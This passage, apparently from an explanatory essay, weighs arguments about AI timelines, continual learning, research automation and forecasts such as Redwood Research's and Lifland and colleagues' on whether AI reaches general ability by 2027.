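Even if the sceptics are right that something important is missing, it might not take long to find. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, discussing a post by Alexander, single out his argument that AI companies are content to scale while scaling works. If it stopped working, he argues, they could all move their money and researchers to looking for a new paradigm at the same time, and would find one if one exists.

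The readers contrasted this with an argument by Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience-minded AI researcher, that a system trained to imitate people can't be made into a continual learner, even by adding reinforcement learning. One reader concluded from his argument that nobody can predict how long it will take to get past the obstacle. Another thought that cost was a bigger obstacle than technology. Companies replace their models every few months, so a copy that had learned a customer's business would have to start again after each upgrade. If scaling slowed, companies would upgrade less often and have more reason to solve the problem.

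How quickly the model learns matters too. A third reader in the same discussion imagined a continual learner that needed 100 times as much practice as a person, so someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times where a human colleague needs five or ten. Nobody would want to train it, so a first version of continual learning might change very little.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the industry builds practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this work would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company can profit from teaching its models Excel this year even if it expects them to learn on their own in three years. Patel was moderately bearish about the short term and extremely bullish about the long term.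 According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

History gives some support to both sides. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. The right general idea was available for decades before anyone could make it work at scale, so a new paradigm may not arrive when people need it. But the wait was long partly because early computers had so little power. Someone who had the missing idea today could test it on very powerful computers almost at once.

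AI could also help with the search, as Davidson assumes in his loop. This only works if research doesn't itself require the missing ability. A model that can run experiments but can't tell which are worth running would speed up the work of a human with a good idea, but might never have one itself. Byrnes's argument is therefore relevant to the 2027 forecasts as well as to what happens afterwards.

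### Where the two sides still part

Both sides can accept rapid progress on work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at fairly difficult programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90 percent success rate, the forecast task length drops to hours or days.

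The sides differ on whether AI research resembles those tasks. Much of it does, since a training run produces a loss and a set of scores. Choosing what to try is harder to check, because finding out whether a choice was good may take months and a lot of compute. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line forecast assumes that models' research judgement will keep improving at its recent rate until it exceeds that of the best human researchers. A company could test this well before the end of 2027 by having models and senior researchers each choose experiments, running both sets, and publishing a blind comparison of which taught it more.

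They also disagree about whether AI needs to learn from little experience. Even if LeCun and Silver are right that people learn in a better way, language models may automate most office work first by reading and practising far more than any person could. Alexander would count that as artificial general intelligence. Someone who cares about human-like ability might not, unless the model could also learn a job that nobody had prepared it for. Marcus's bet with Brundage falls due at the end of 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to do all white-collar work.
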